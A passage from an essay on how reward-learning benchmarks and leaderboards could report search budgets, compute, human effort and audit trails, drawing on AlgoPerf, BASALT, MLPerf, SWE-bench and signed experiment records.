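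Testing the code isn't a complete answer either. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and the materials worked for 44% of those, or about 18% of all the papers. The conferences' committees for evaluating such materials made no statistically significant difference to how many papers provided them or how often they worked.

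### Audit trails for benchmarks and for entries

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". His example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after checking the public tasks and finding about 30% of them broken. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken, so nobody else could recalculate the scores without them.

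Ganhotra wants each score to come with the results of a manual review, any requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, and the steps taken against leaked test data. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants a second score for that part. He would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks.

A reward-learning benchmark should report on both the test itself, as his audit trail does, and the methods being tested, as most of the columns proposed here do. An audit of the test would include, for example, the constant-reward baseline, which shows how many points an agent can earn without learning the goal.

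For the entries, Keita and Homan propose signed records of each experiment. Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside the training program and records the code, printed results and hardware use. An outside service then signs a digital fingerprint of the record, which makes later changes detectable. The service logs each run when it ends, including failed runs, and the final record gives the number of runs and how many the researchers kept. One published example lists a single run of 2 hours and 23 minutes.

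This would let readers partly check the number of configurations a team says it tried. It wouldn't cover runs made without the tool, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system could feed the tool false data. They also have an interest in the proposal, since they built the tool. No such record could show whether a researcher had looked at the true reward on another computer, or how long people spent writing scripts.

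### Burden, secrecy and false reports

Extra reporting burdens small teams most. In the invented example, five new runs for the score would use 10,000 GPU-hours for A's team, a quarter of what it spent on its search. C's team would need only 100 GPU-hours, but that would double its total compute. Most of the other entries take little extra work, because a team that logs its runs already has the search count, the compute and the selection signal. Organizers can also accept three runs instead of five, with a wider interval. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended the same reduction for AlgoPerf after the first competition, and calculated that it would save 40% of the compute.

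Organizers also carry a burden, as Zhao and colleagues note that operators of prominent leaderboards already handle thousands of user discussions, many about failed evaluations, outdated scores and unclear documentation. A sensible required minimum would be the score with its interval, the number of configurations, the selection signal and the GPU-hours. Teams could leave the other cells blank, and the table would mark them as undisclosed.

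Companies may refuse to report even the minimum, because compute figures can reveal how much they are investing. MLPerf partly solves this problem for code by letting research systems identify private programs by a version number or checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, while the model and training procedure stay open to review. Keita and Homan suggest tiers of disclosure, with a basic tier that leaves out hardware details. A reward-learning benchmark could accept broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours, and list companies that decline in a separate table. Readers would lose a direct comparison with some of the strongest systems, but they can't fairly compare methods whose budgets are unknown.

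False or careless reports are a bigger problem for human hours than for compute. Few people record how long they spend on a script, and a team that wants its method to look easy will guess low. Ranges help here as well, since a reader choosing between methods mainly needs to know whether a new task takes ten hours of work or a thousand. Organizers should label these entries as declared and never rank by them. This weakens the incentive to understate hours, although authors could still quote the figures in their papers.

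### More columns and more winners

Extra columns also give authors more ways to claim a win. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel each promoted the results that favored their own chips. Nvidia emphasized its records on the model DeepSeek-R1, for which AMD had submitted no results. AMD emphasized comparisons between eight-chip systems, and Intel focused on workstations. All three claimed top spots, and the article concluded that the results did not produce a simple ranking.

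The number of methods on the Pareto frontier grows quickly as columns are added. Suppose ten methods are ranked at random on each column, independently of the other columns. With one column, one method is on the frontier. With two columns, the average is about 2.9, with three about 5.1, and with eight about 9.7. At eight columns, then, almost no method has a rival that beats it on everything. Real columns are related, so the true numbers would differ, but readers clearly can't identify a winner from a table with many columns alone.

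Merging the columns into one score would bring back the instability of combined rankings. A better defense is for organizers to choose a few standard comparisons before they see any results, such as the best score achieved without using the true reward in 200, 2,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, including the search. Authors could still advertise other columns, but readers would know which comparisons the authors did not choose. Authors can also make misleading claims when a table lacks such columns, and readers then have less information to catch them.

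### Fixed budgets and tuning by organizers

Organizers could avoid most of this reporting by giving everyone the same budget, as BASALT did with its limits on compute and feedback. This would produce a single ranking that doesn't depend on what entrants say they used, as long as the organizers retrain the entries. But the ranking would hold only for that budget. In the invented example, C would rank first with a limit of 200 GPU-hours, and B would rank first with a limit of 2,000. AlgoPerf's external-tuning rule allows five configurations, which is about the number at which DiLoCo had its advantage in the 2026 experiment, and a larger allowance would favor NAdamW or Muon. Entrants also shift their effort toward whatever isn't limited, as BASALT's teams could do with scripts.

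The other alternative is for organizers to do the tuning. This removes unequal search budgets and unreported runs from the final comparison and gives every method the same selection signal. It also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight chips each, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours. The organizers still depended on the entrants for sensible search ranges, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* warns that these take substantial care to define. If organizers chose the ranges themselves, they could easily favor the methods they knew best.

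Repeated training runs are much harder to require in reward learning because they may need new human feedback. AlgoPerf's external-tuning rule requires 25 training runs per task (five configurations times five repetitions). If each run needed new feedback at BASALT's limit of ten hours for all four tasks, one entry would take 250 hours of human work, almost as long as paid workers spent judging the whole 2022 competition. Organizers could reuse one fixed set of comparisons, but this would rule out methods that ask people about the agent's latest behavior. They could instead have a program answer from the true reward, but then the benchmark would no longer test how a method copes with human mistakes.

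Disclosure takes far less work than retuning and covers every budget, but organizers have to take part of it on trust. They can limit this problem by collecting the columns from everyone and retuning only the top few entries, much as BASALT retrained only its finalists. At 250 hours of feedback per entry, retuning three entries would take 750 hours, compared with 2,750 for all 11 teams in the 2022 results.
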